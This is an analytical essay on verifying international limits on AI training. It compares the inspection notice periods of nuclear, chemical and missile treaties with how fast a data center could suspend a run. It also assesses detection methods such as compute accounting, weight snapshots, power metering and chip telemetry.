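A centrifuge enrichment plant is probably the closest nuclear counterpart to a data center, because the same machines can do both permitted and forbidden work. The plant spins uranium gas in many centrifuges to raise the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Pipes connect the centrifuges into groups called cascades. Most power reactors need uranium with 3 to 5 percent of this isotope, while weapons usually need about 90 percent. An operator could produce weapons material by changing the connections between cascades or sending enriched gas through them again.

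Inspectors therefore want to see the cascade halls. Plant owners have good reason to keep them out, since centrifuge designs are valuable secrets that could help another country build its own plant. In the early 1980s, states with centrifuge technology and the inspectorates worked on a compromise in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. American participants compared inspection strategies that allowed different degrees of access to the halls.

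The result was an arrangement called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may ask to enter a cascade hall a few times a year, on dates the operator cannot predict. Accounts usually give two hours as the longest the operator may make them wait. The usual explanation is that this gives staff enough time to cover sensitive equipment, but not enough to reconnect the pipes and remove the signs of forbidden enrichment.

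On this account, the negotiators first estimated how long concealment would take and then set a shorter limit on the delay before inspectors get access. The same method would give a much lower limit for a training run, which an operator can save and stop within minutes. Negotiators would also have to specify which evidence the limit protects, because moving a pipe takes longer than ending a program.

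How much inspections delay a training run also depends on how often they happen. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. That averages a little over two per facility each year, far fewer than the monthly visits that would seriously delay a run.

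### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and opens civilian chemical plants to inspection. Notice for routine inspections ranges from as little as 24 hours for facilities that make the most dangerous chemicals to 120 hours for plants that use chemicals with large civilian markets. If an AI agreement followed the same logic, ordinary commercial data centers might get the longest notice, even though some of them could run forbidden training.

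A state that suspects a violation can also demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, declared or not. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose director-general must name the site to the host state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only by a three-quarters majority.

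The next table shows the latest times allowed, in hours after the host state receives notice, assuming the inspectors land exactly 12 hours after notice. It combines the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* with a timeline in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin from the US agency that escorts inspectors at commercial sites.

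| Event | Declared site | Undeclared site |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors land | 12 | 12 |
| Host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 24 | 24 |
| Inspectors reach the perimeter | 36, or 48 if the host proposes a different perimeter | 48 |
| Inspectors get access to the site | 39 or 51 | 120 |
| Inspection ends | 123 or 135 | 204 |

Most of the delay at an undeclared site comes from talks about its perimeter. The host has up to 36 hours after the inspectors land to bring them to the site. If the two sides still disagree about the perimeter, they can negotiate there for another 72 hours, after which the host's version becomes final. These periods add up to the treaty's limit of 108 hours after landing, or 120 hours after notice. The host can use the talks to gain three days but not to exclude a building, because its perimeter must contain the whole area the requesting state specified.

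At a declared site, the two sides already have an agreed boundary, so inspectors get access after a briefing of at most three hours. They would therefore be able to enter a data center that its government had declared in advance within about two days, compared with five for one it had kept secret, even though surprise would be most valuable at the secret one.

In the United States, a company may get less warning than the government does. After the OPCW notifies the State Department, the department decides when to tell the facility. It must then ask for the owner's consent through the escort agency. If the owner refuses, the Justice Department can seek a criminal warrant whose terms may affect the inspection. Giving the company later notice could help inspectors catch it hiding a run from its own government, but would make no difference if the government itself was breaking the agreement.

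A state that suspects a violation can also give the other state extra warning by asking for clarification first. A US facility has five working days to answer such a request. The convention doesn't require this step, so a state that wants surprise can skip it.

No one knows how well these deadlines would work in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in May 2006 that no challenge inspection had taken place anywhere, and there appears to have been none since. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states do not request them when a great power backs the suspected violator.

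### What the host may hide

Once inspectors reach the site of a challenge inspection, they negotiate with the host over which places they may enter and what they may do there, under a system called managed access. The host must allow as much access as it can, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, or ask the inspectors to choose a sample of buildings instead of seeing them all.

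The list of protective measures also includes "logging off of computer systems and turning off of data indicating devices". This restricts inspectors little at a chemical plant, where they can still take samples, look at the pipes and tanks, and ask for records, but it would restrict them more at a data center, where they have come to inspect the computers.

On a narrow reading of the rule, logging off only ends a person's session at a terminal, and a training run would continue on the cluster. Permission to turn off data displays might do more harm, because in a data center these could include power meters and screens showing how busy the chips are. If a host read the rule broadly enough to shut down the computers themselves, it could end the activity under investigation and call this a protective measure.

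The convention forbids a host from using managed access to conceal a violation, and requires it to make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered or closed off is not part of one. For example, the host could lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. This may be enough to rule out a chemical reactor, but a row of servers looks much the same whatever program it is running. An AI agreement would need some other way for the host to meet this duty, such as records that inspectors could trust.

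The convention's rules on leaving the site would also work poorly for AI training sites. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, the host must begin recording every land, air and water vehicle that leaves the area named by the requesting state. The inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter and may examine vehicles, subject to managed access. They may not search people or the private cars that staff go home in.

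At a data center, this monitoring would make it hard to remove thousands of servers unnoticed after the first day. But unlike a chemical weapon, which has to leave through a gate, a saved model can be sent over a network, and this monitoring would not detect that. To provide equivalent protection, an AI agreement would also have to cover the site's network connections.

### Missile and bomber bases

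New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, gave longer warning of inspectors' arrival but kept their destination more secret. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a US commentary written for the Senate, the inspecting side had to announce its arrival at least 32 hours ahead, during normal working hours, but did not have to name the site until four hours after landing.

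The host then had 24 hours to bring the inspectors to the site, followed by up to an hour of preliminaries. If the inspectors gave the minimum notice and every later step took as long as the treaty allowed, the wait from the first notice would be:

32 + 4 + 24 + 1 = 61 hours

The base itself had at most 25 hours' notice, counted from when the inspectors named it. Before the inspectors named it, every site they could reach from the same airport had to prepare for a possible visit. Under a similar rule for AI, an operator with something to hide would have to either suspend runs at many data centers or gamble on which one the inspectors would pick.

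According to the commentary, the 24-hour limit on travel was meant to allow safe transport and to reduce late arrivals caused by weather. The negotiators could base the limit on transport because another rule dealt with concealment. Within an hour of learning which base the inspectors had chosen, the host had to restrict the movement of missiles, bombers and anything large enough to contain them. It also had to restrict work on the warheads and the opening of missile silos.

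This freeze protected the evidence while the inspectors travelled. It worked because missiles are large, slow to move and visible to satellites. A similar rule for AI might require an operator to leave its clusters running as they were when it learned of the visit. But the operator could save and stop a run in far less than the hour allowed for the freeze to begin, and satellites could not show whether it had complied.

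Another New START rule may be easier to adapt. Before leaving for a base, inspectors learned how many of its missiles or bombers were there. If fewer than half of a base's land-based missiles were present, inspectors could choose another site or go home without using up a visit. The threshold was 30 percent for submarine-launched missiles and 70 percent for bombers. An AI agreement could similarly let inspectors choose another data center if the operator reported that most of the chips at the first one were idle. Inspectors would then waste fewer visits on clusters that had just stopped.

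That quota was small, allowing each side ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites, such as storage and repair facilities. Inspections could last up to 30 hours at air bases and, in most cases, up to 24 hours at other sites, though the two sides could agree to add up to eight hours. A 24-hour inspection would leave a suspended training run idle for less than a third as long as an 84-hour chemical inspection would.

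None of these rules applies today. According to TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026), Russia closed its facilities to New START inspections in August 2022, arguing that Western sanctions had made it impossible for Russian inspectors to reach the United States because of closed airspace, visa problems and difficulties with payments. Meeting a deadline set in hours depends on flights and paperwork that inspectors do not control.

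New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026), leaving the US and Russia with no binding limits on their nuclear arsenals (Averre, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, 2026). On 19 November, they and China announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps toward limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). The US and Russia would therefore have to negotiate an AI inspection system without a working nuclear one between them to build on.

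### Inspectors who never leave

Some inspectors don't need to give notice because they live next to the site. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. For thirteen years, they watched every truck that left the gate to check that none carried a banned missile, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

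Stationing inspectors permanently at a site removes the access delay only for the places they may enter. At Votkinsk, inspectors watched what left through the gate, which suited a ban on a large object. Inspectors who watched only the gate of a data center would learn when new chips arrived but not what the chips were doing. To detect a training run, they would need access to the machine halls or to instruments installed there.

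### What AI proposals say about notice

Researchers who propose inspections of AI data centers have paid more attention to what inspectors should examine than to how soon they should be let in. Wasil and colleagues call for challenge inspections on short notice. Going by existing treaties, short notice could mean the two hours the IAEA gives when it is already on a site, or the 12 hours given under the Chemical Weapons Convention, followed by days of negotiation.

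The proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University doesn't specify a notice period in hours either. They leave the practical rules on access to later work and focus on the kind of organization an AI treaty would need. Their evidence is a database of 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In that database, permanent international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

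They take this as support for a system that relies mainly on continuous monitoring. A global network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, along with measurements that operators supply voluntarily. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked suspicious or a member state asked.

Under the plan, unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. In the chemical convention, the 12 hours of notice begin only after a government decides to make an accusation, which may take weeks or never happen. An automatic trigger would remove that delay but would not shorten the journey to the site. It would also have to distinguish suspicious changes in activity from the ordinary stops that large runs make almost every day.

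Inspectors also have to be ready to leave. Before requesting a challenge inspection, a state can ask the OPCW to confirm that it can act immediately, which suggests that the convention's drafters did not take this for granted. An AI inspectorate could find it harder, because short notice is of little use without available staff who can read a training log, and such people may earn much more in industry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

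Other proposals would make notice less important by having people or equipment in place beforehand. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues begins with ongoing physical access to the chips, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues include monitoring devices attached to the chips among their methods. Both ideas work only at sites the inspectors already know about. If one state suspected another of running a hidden cluster, inspectors would still have to announce themselves, travel there and negotiate access, much as they would at an undeclared chemical plant.

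### Notice and access compared

The next table lists the notice periods with the longest access delays. Unless otherwise noted, the delay runs from the first notice, assuming inspectors give only the minimum warning.

| Regime | Minimum notice | Longest access delay |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, ad hoc inspections | 24 hours or one week, depending on the purpose | No fixed maximum |
| IAEA, Additional Protocol | 24 hours in most cases | No fixed maximum |
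| IAEA, Additional Protocol, inspectors already on site | 2 hours | No fixed maximum |
| IAEA, unannounced access to cascade halls | None | 2 hours from the request |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, routine inspection | 24 to 120 hours, by type of plant | Notice period plus any remaining travel and the briefing |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection of a declared site | 12 hours before landing | 39 hours, or 51 if the host proposes a different perimeter |
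| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection of an undeclared site | 12 hours before landing | 120 hours |
| New START (expired) | 32 hours before landing | 61 hours, or 25 from the naming of the site |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, permanent monitoring (ended) | None | Almost none at the factory gate |

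## Whether the evidence can disappear before inspectors arrive

An operator can save and stop a pretraining run on 100,000 chips in about 5 to 80 minutes. Apart from permanent monitoring, the shortest access delay in existing inspection systems is two hours. The operator can therefore make sure that inspectors find idle chips instead of a forbidden run in progress. But inspectors can also ask what the chips were doing last month, and stopping the run doesn't change that.

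### One run and five access delays

In this example, an operator is training a model with 2 trillion weights, whose checkpoint takes up 24 terabytes, and learns of the inspection at hour zero. How long it takes to stop the run depends mainly on the storage system and on how quickly people decide to stop.

| Stage | Fast stop | Slow stop |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to stop | Immediate | 30 min |
| Finishing the current step | 20 s | 20 s |
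| Saving the checkpoint | 4 min | 40 min |
| Reducing power | No limit on speed | 7 min |
| Total | About 5 min | About 77 min |

The next table compares these totals with five access delays. Inspectors stay for 84 hours after they get access, and the run restarts in 10 minutes once they leave.

| Access delay | Closest precedent | Margin, fast stop | Margin, slow stop | First new step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
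| None | Permanent monitoring | None | None | – |
| 2 hours | Cascade halls of enrichment plants | 1 h 55 min | 43 min | 86 h 10 min |
| 24 hours | Most visits under the Additional Protocol, if inspectors get in as soon as the notice ends | 23 h 55 min | 22 h 43 min | 108 h 10 min |
| 48 hours | Chemical challenge inspection, declared site | 47 h 55 min | 46 h 43 min | 132 h 10 min |
| 120 hours | Chemical challenge inspection, undeclared site | 119 h 55 min | 118 h 43 min | 204 h 10 min |

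If inspection involves no delay, the inspectors or their instruments are already in place and observe the run before anyone can stop it. In every other case, the operator has more than enough time to stop the run before inspectors arrive.

Only the two-hour delay is nearly short enough for inspectors to catch the slow stop in progress. Even then, saving would have to take about 83 minutes, which means writing less than 5 gigabytes per second. ByteDance's earlier system wrote twice as fast as that on a much smaller cluster. The operator could also skip the final save or, in a reinforcement-learning run, discard unfinished rollouts, and would lose little work either way.

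Meta measured the step and restart times on a cluster of about this size. The restart time assumes that the machines stay on. The save times apply rates that ByteDance measured on 8,960 and 4,096 chips to a checkpoint larger than any in those tests. The model size, the length of the visit, the power limit of 10 megawatts a minute and the half hour for the decision are assumptions. The half hour matches OpenAI's limit for checking an alert.

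Errors in these figures could change the result for a two-hour delay but are very unlikely to change it for a longer one. With a 24-hour delay, even the slow stop would succeed unless the whole cluster wrote less than 0.3 gigabytes per second.

### What ends with the run and what remains

Perishable evidence exists only while the run is active. Durable evidence remains after the run stops, though an operator can remove or alter some kinds more easily than others.

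| Evidence | After the run stops | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Running processes, chip memory, network traffic | Gone within minutes | That training is under way |
| Checkpoint | Must survive if the run is to resume | Which model it was and how far training had gone |
| The operator's logs | Remain unless someone deletes or changes them | What the operator ran, if they are genuine |
| Meter records held by others | Remain | When the chips worked, and perhaps at what |
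| Staff knowledge | Remains | That the run existed and what it was for |
| Chips | Remain for days at least | How much training the site could have done |

The checkpoint would be excellent evidence, but inspectors can't count on finding it. A 24-terabyte checkpoint takes up about a hundredth of a percent of a 200-petabyte storage system. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls verifiably deleting weights an unsolved problem. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines, and the weights of a leading open model take up only about 1 terabyte. Inspectors who find no checkpoint therefore cannot conclude that there was no run.

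Chips are much harder to remove. At eight chips per server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. To empty the building within a 120-hour delay, staff would have to take out more than 100 servers an hour, day and night. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave. Inspectors could use the count to estimate the site's computing capacity, but not to determine what the chips had been used for.

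People also remember what they worked on, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, many of which would also help uncover a suspended run. Researchers usually leave a paper trail because the work is hard to do without recording ideas and experiments.

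Scher points to a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Baker and colleagues think such programs are ready to use, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

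Evidence that would otherwise disappear can be preserved if something records it in time. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that store a random sample of the data passing between machines. A utility's power records could show that a cluster ran at full power for weeks and went idle an hour after the inspection notice. But the readings are several minutes apart, too far apart to show the rapid power swings that distinguish training from other work.

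### Accounting for past use

If an operator can stop a training run before inspectors arrive, inspections that only look at what is running at that moment are useless. Inspections are still useful if the operator has to account for what its chips did before it received notice.

If a run has used 100,000 chips for 30 days, it has used 72 million chip-hours. Suspending the run keeps that total from growing during the inspectors' visit, but the operator still has to explain the chip-hours already used.

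Scher and Thiergart call this approach compute accounting. Combined with the more detailed version by Baker and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. The operator registers its chips and declares what it used them for, including the code, the data and the resulting models.
2. Inspectors test whether the declarations are true. For example, they pick random pieces of the declared work and have a computer that both sides trust repeat them.
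3. Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, provide a separate estimate of how much computing took place.
4. Inspectors subtract the confirmed work from the total. The site passes if too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

Baker and colleagues describe three signs of undeclared work: declared jobs seem needlessly slow, the chips use more power than those jobs require, or detailed physical measurements differ from what those jobs should produce.

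The accuracy required of compute accounting depends on the size of the forbidden run. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. A run as large as Llama 3's, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, needs at least 10.6 million chip-hours, or 15 percent of the cluster's total for the month. Inspectors who confirmed 90 percent of the chip-hours could therefore rule it out. But a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues needs only about 280,000 chip-hours, or 0.4 percent of the total. Training never reaches a chip's full speed, but even at 40 percent of it, the run would take only about 1 percent. To rule out a run that small, inspectors would have to confirm more than 99 percent of the chip-hours.

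Almost everything has to be in place before the notice: the chip register, the declarations, the sensors and a trusted computer for the repeated work. Scher and Thiergart say the trusted computer would be hard to provide. They also warn that showing the remaining chip-hours are too few is not simple, and that better algorithms and training spread over many sites make this harder.

One proposal would avoid some of this work by limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only enough external bandwidth for text. The chips could run a model that answers users' questions, but they could not efficiently exchange gradients with other groups. Inspectors could probably check this limit even when the chips are idle.

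### Snapshots of the weights

Chips could keep evidence of the models they have trained. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for this that relies on hashes and on firmware, the basic software built into a chip. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and it is practically impossible to find other data that gives the same code.

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the operator's storage. It also computes a hash of the copy and keeps it where only the firmware can write, or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.
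2. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings, the random seed and a series of checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random. They compare the serial numbers with a register of owners, read the hashes and look for physical tampering.
4. For each hash, the operator must supply the matching weights and the transcript of the run that produced them.
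5. A trusted computer starts from one checkpoint in the transcript, repeats the training up to the next and compares the results. They should match closely, though not exactly, because of rounding errors. It does this for a few randomly chosen segments, since repeating the entire run would cost as much as the original.
6. Inspectors check the confirmed transcript against the agreement's rules.

The timing in the first step has to be random. If the operator knew when the next snapshot was due, it could put other data in the chip's memory first.

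A suspension has little effect on this method because the hashes are already stored. Let φ be the share of a site's chips that the run uses, *f* the average number of snapshots per chip per day and *t* the number of days of training. The probability that a randomly chosen chip holds at least one snapshot from the run is:

q = φ(1 − e^(−ft))

If inspectors examine *s* chips, the probability of finding at least one snapshot is 1 − (1 − q)ˢ. Shavit's examples use one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, so *f* is 0.1. After 30 days of training, inspectors who want at least a 90 percent chance would have to examine:

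| Share of the site's chips in the run | Chips to examine |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 1% | 242 |

Suppose the operator stops the run when the notice arrives, the inspectors get access 120 hours later, and they consider only the last 30 days. The run was active for 25 of those days. If it used every chip, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot falls from 95 percent to 92, so five days' warning barely helps the operator.

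A snapshot taken before a run exceeds the permitted size does not prove a violation, because the operator might have stopped there. Shavit's calculations therefore cover runs of at least twice the limit, although inspectors could compensate by halving the size they look for.

The number of inspectors needed to catch large runs seems manageable. Shavit estimates that catching runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take roughly 232,000 chip checks a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

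The hardware is a bigger obstacle. Every chip would need firmware that the owner cannot replace, a permanent identity and packaging that reveals tampering. Many existing chips lack these features. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current AI chips would withstand a determined state, and they estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Shavit relies partly on physical inspection to compensate for weak chip security, since most attacks on a chip's hardware leave damage that an inspector could find.

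Nobody has yet proved that the transcript check is secure. Shavit took it from proof of learning, a technique that lets developers prove they trained a model. Other researchers have found ways to fool that technique. An operator trying to hide a violation may also spend more on a false transcript than the original run cost. The firmware would also need a way to recognize training, because scientists use the same chips for other work, such as climate modeling.

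### Detecting training from power and telemetry

A power meter works without relying on the chips. If inspectors own the meter and keep its readings elsewhere, the operator can stop adding to the readings by stopping the run, but cannot erase those already recorded. At two 4-byte readings a second, a month's record takes up about 20 megabytes.

Kimpson and colleagues tested in simulation whether they could detect training from such a record. A training run's power use swings at a rate that drifts as machines slow down and recover. Their software divides a five-minute record into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures which frequencies stand out in each piece, and looks for one that stays strong while changing only gradually. Answering users' requests also produces large fluctuations, but without a steady rhythm.

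When the simulated operator did not try to hide, the software detected at least 96 percent of training runs and raised false alarms on 1 percent of the records that contained no training run. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of perfectly regular runs but only 23 percent of runs whose rhythm drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

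A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute period is too high for continuous use, because a day has 288 such periods and a compliant site would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the results from successive periods into one test, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run. Against the strongest concealment method they tried, which hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, this test caught 44 percent of runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day. Longer monitoring would have caught almost none of the rest.

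In a small experiment, that attempt also increased the computation needed to reach the same model quality by 93 percent. With the same increase, a 54-day frontier run would take about 104 days, while monthly 84-hour pauses would lengthen the original run by only 13 percent. Permanent metering could therefore slow a forbidden run far more than visits do, even when the metering fails to detect the run. But the experiment used a model with 30 million weights, tens of thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and the increase may not be the same at frontier scale.

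How well the method would work at a real data center is uncertain. Kimpson and colleagues have no recordings from a working facility. They based the simulated training on published measurements, but had to devise their own model of the power used to answer users' requests and have not compared it with real traces. The false-alarm rates hold only if compliant sites behave as they do in the simulation.

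It is also unclear whether the software can detect cycles as slow as those in the largest training runs. It looks for 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second, while a step on Meta's largest cluster takes 20 seconds, or 0.05 cycles a second. The strongest swings that Choukse and colleagues found were faster than 0.05 cycles a second, so there may be enough variation within each step for the software to detect. If not, inspectors could search for slower cycles, but they would need longer pieces of the record.

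Some equipment and permitted work could also interfere with the test. Batteries that smooth a site's demand may flatten the signal before it reaches the meter, so inspectors would then need another meter closer to the chips. Running a finished model on a large batch of test questions may produce a rhythm like that of training. The power-control system of a single Nvidia A100 also produces its own rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known rhythms for each site. If an agreement permits small training runs, their method cannot measure the size of a detected run.

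In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used real hardware instead. Nvidia's chips already report power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities, and reading these values once a second does not slow the chips down. Using data from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, the team trained software to distinguish AI training from other work. The software was right 98.2 percent of the time, but its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent against the hardest disguised workloads.

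The largest tests used eight chips in one machine. In the ordinary tests, the software mistook other work for training about 3 percent of the time. If that rate held in a data center with 12,500 such machines and no training, the software would flag about 380 of them. A single flag is a reason to look more closely, but flags on all 12,500 machines at once would be hard to attribute to error.

Rahman and Tajdari's method depends on accurate readings from the chips. If the suspected violator rents its chips, the cloud company can collect and keep the readings. An operator that owns its chips controls the software that collects the readings, so the hardware would have to prevent the operator from changing them.

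| Method | Needed before the notice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Chip register, declarations, sensors, trusted computer | Proposals, with no complete system |
| Weight snapshots | Secure firmware, transcripts, register of owners, trusted computer | Proposal with an unproven check of the transcript |
| Facility power | Fast meter that the inspectors own | Simulation |
| Chip telemetry | Readings that the operator cannot alter | Tests on up to eight chips |

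### False records, idle chips and secrets

Relying on records gives an operator a reason to falsify them. Logs that only the operator writes are weak evidence, and Scher expects signed statements from several employees to be useless against a highly competent violator. A false account is harder to maintain if it must agree with readings from a meter the inspectors own, the number of chips, the results of rerunning parts of the training, and what staff say in interviews. Scher would also compare the records with things outsiders can see, such as product releases.

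Shavit suggests two further safeguards. At the start of a run, before anyone knows what the snapshots will contain, the firmware could store a hash of the planned data and settings to commit the operator to them. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger wouldn't know what to prepare for. But committing in advance is difficult in reinforcement learning, because the run generates much of its data during training.

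None of this helps if the forbidden run took place at an undeclared data center, because the operator can still keep accurate records at the declared one. Baker and colleagues note that a verification system is roughly as reliable as its weakest part. Accounting for past use therefore also requires tracking chips from the factory onward to make sure no large number is missing.

An idle cluster is poor evidence of guilt. If planned stops were as common as in Meta's Llama 3 run and occurred at random, 58 percent of 24-hour periods would include at least one. A cluster that goes idle soon after every inspection notice and stays idle until the inspectors leave is more suspicious, since routine stops are usually much shorter. But this pattern still doesn't show what the chips were doing before they went idle.

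Baker and colleagues recommend responding to ambiguous findings in stages. Inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then investigate the specific point, then demand more intrusive checks for a limited purpose. Temporary shutdowns and partial penalties would come last. With compute accounting in place, inspectors could start by asking for a breakdown of the previous month's chip-hours, which an innocent operator should be able to provide.

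Under some agreements, inspectors might even want to find chips idle. Barnett suggests that if states cannot trust any method of monitoring chips, they could, as a last resort, switch them off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they are off. This would be simple to check but would also end permitted uses.

Access on this scale could expose the secrets of leading AI companies, including their weights, training data and methods. Shavit's system would first give inspectors only hashes of the transcript. The data would enter only the trusted computer, which has no outside connection and reports whether the checks succeeded. Operators who do not want inspectors in their buildings could remove the storage and send the selected chips to a neutral site.

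For sensors, Baker and colleagues recommend simple published designs that both sides can examine, with strict limits on the data that leaves the site. The host's staff would accompany inspectors at all times, as they have for decades in nuclear arms control. Power readings and chip telemetry contain no code, weights or training data, so they reveal much less than a transcript, but they also prove less. Inspectors might sensibly start with them and open transcripts only where the readings raise doubts.

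Military data centers are likely to be the hardest case. Barnett thinks world leaders would probably refuse such intrusive inspections today. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted close monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust, and Barnett expects fear of a catastrophic race could change leaders' minds about AI as well.

### Resident inspectors or shorter notice

Cutting an access delay from 24 hours to two would still leave the operator enough time to stop the run. To catch a well-prepared operator while the run is still going, inspectors would have to reach the equipment within about five minutes of giving notice. Inspectors who have to travel to the site couldn't do that, and even those already at the gate might not manage it.

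Resident inspectors could see the evidence before it disappears. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, according to Scher, who suggests placing auditors in high-risk AI organizations in the same way. In the nuclear case, though, a government inspects domestic plants under its own laws. A foreign inspector in a company's or an army's data center would be much harder to accept.

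Resident inspectors would depend on the same instruments as everyone else to recognize training, but they could protect those instruments and use them better. They could check every day that the meters and cameras are intact, pick chips for examination without warning, and ask about an unexpected stop while the people responsible are still in the room.

The number of people needed is manageable. Covering one post around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours a week, so 50 data centers would need about 250 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. Barnett reports that most AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centers, which makes permanent staffing more realistic than for thousands of small ones. However, a meter is cheaper than five people, and at a site with reliable instruments, a resident inspector might add little to detecting training itself.

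Shorter notice still helps preserve evidence that takes time to remove. In two hours, staff could stop a run but could remove at most a few of 12,500 servers. They would also have less time to alter documents or agree on what to tell interviewers.

The risk that evidence disappears before inspectors arrive matters most at undeclared sites, which have no resident inspectors, sensors or declared workloads. Weight snapshots could still work there if the chips had left the factory with the right firmware. Inspectors could read the stored hashes and ask for the matching transcripts, and Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt.
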